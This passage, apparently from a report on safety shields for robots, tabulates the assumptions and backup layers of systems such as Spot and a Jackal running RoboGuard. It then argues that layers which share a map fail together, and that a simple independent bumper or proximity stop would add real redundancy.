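| WiFi car | Delay of at most two steps; an unpublished range of leader speeds | Reads the age of each command, but has no described response to a longer delay | None described |
| Race car | Correct map and motion model, with no error bound | None described | None described |
| Quadrotor | Known equations of motion, noise and vehicle acceleration | Rejects actions that would separate the drone from its model, but doesn't test the noise | None described |
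| Hot-dog robots | Simple gripper motion; correct object positions | None described | None described |
| Spot | Correct formulas, facts and predicted effects of actions | An expert checks the formulas beforehand; nothing checks the facts | Spot's own controller handles balance and obstacles |
| Jackal | Complete, current map; suitable generated rules | Rewrites the rules as the map grows; nothing checks the map | The planner rejects unreachable destinations, and its language model refuses some requests |

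Spot and the Jackal come closest to using a shield as one layer among several. Layers help most when they fail for different reasons. If two layers each miss one danger in 100 independently, both miss the same danger only once in 10,000. But RoboGuard and the Jackal's planner use the same map, so both would miss a person who isn't on it. If such shared errors caused half of each layer's failures, both layers would miss at least one danger in 200. A bumper switch or a separate proximity sensor that stops the motors without using the map would be much simpler than a second language model, and it could still work when the map is wrong.
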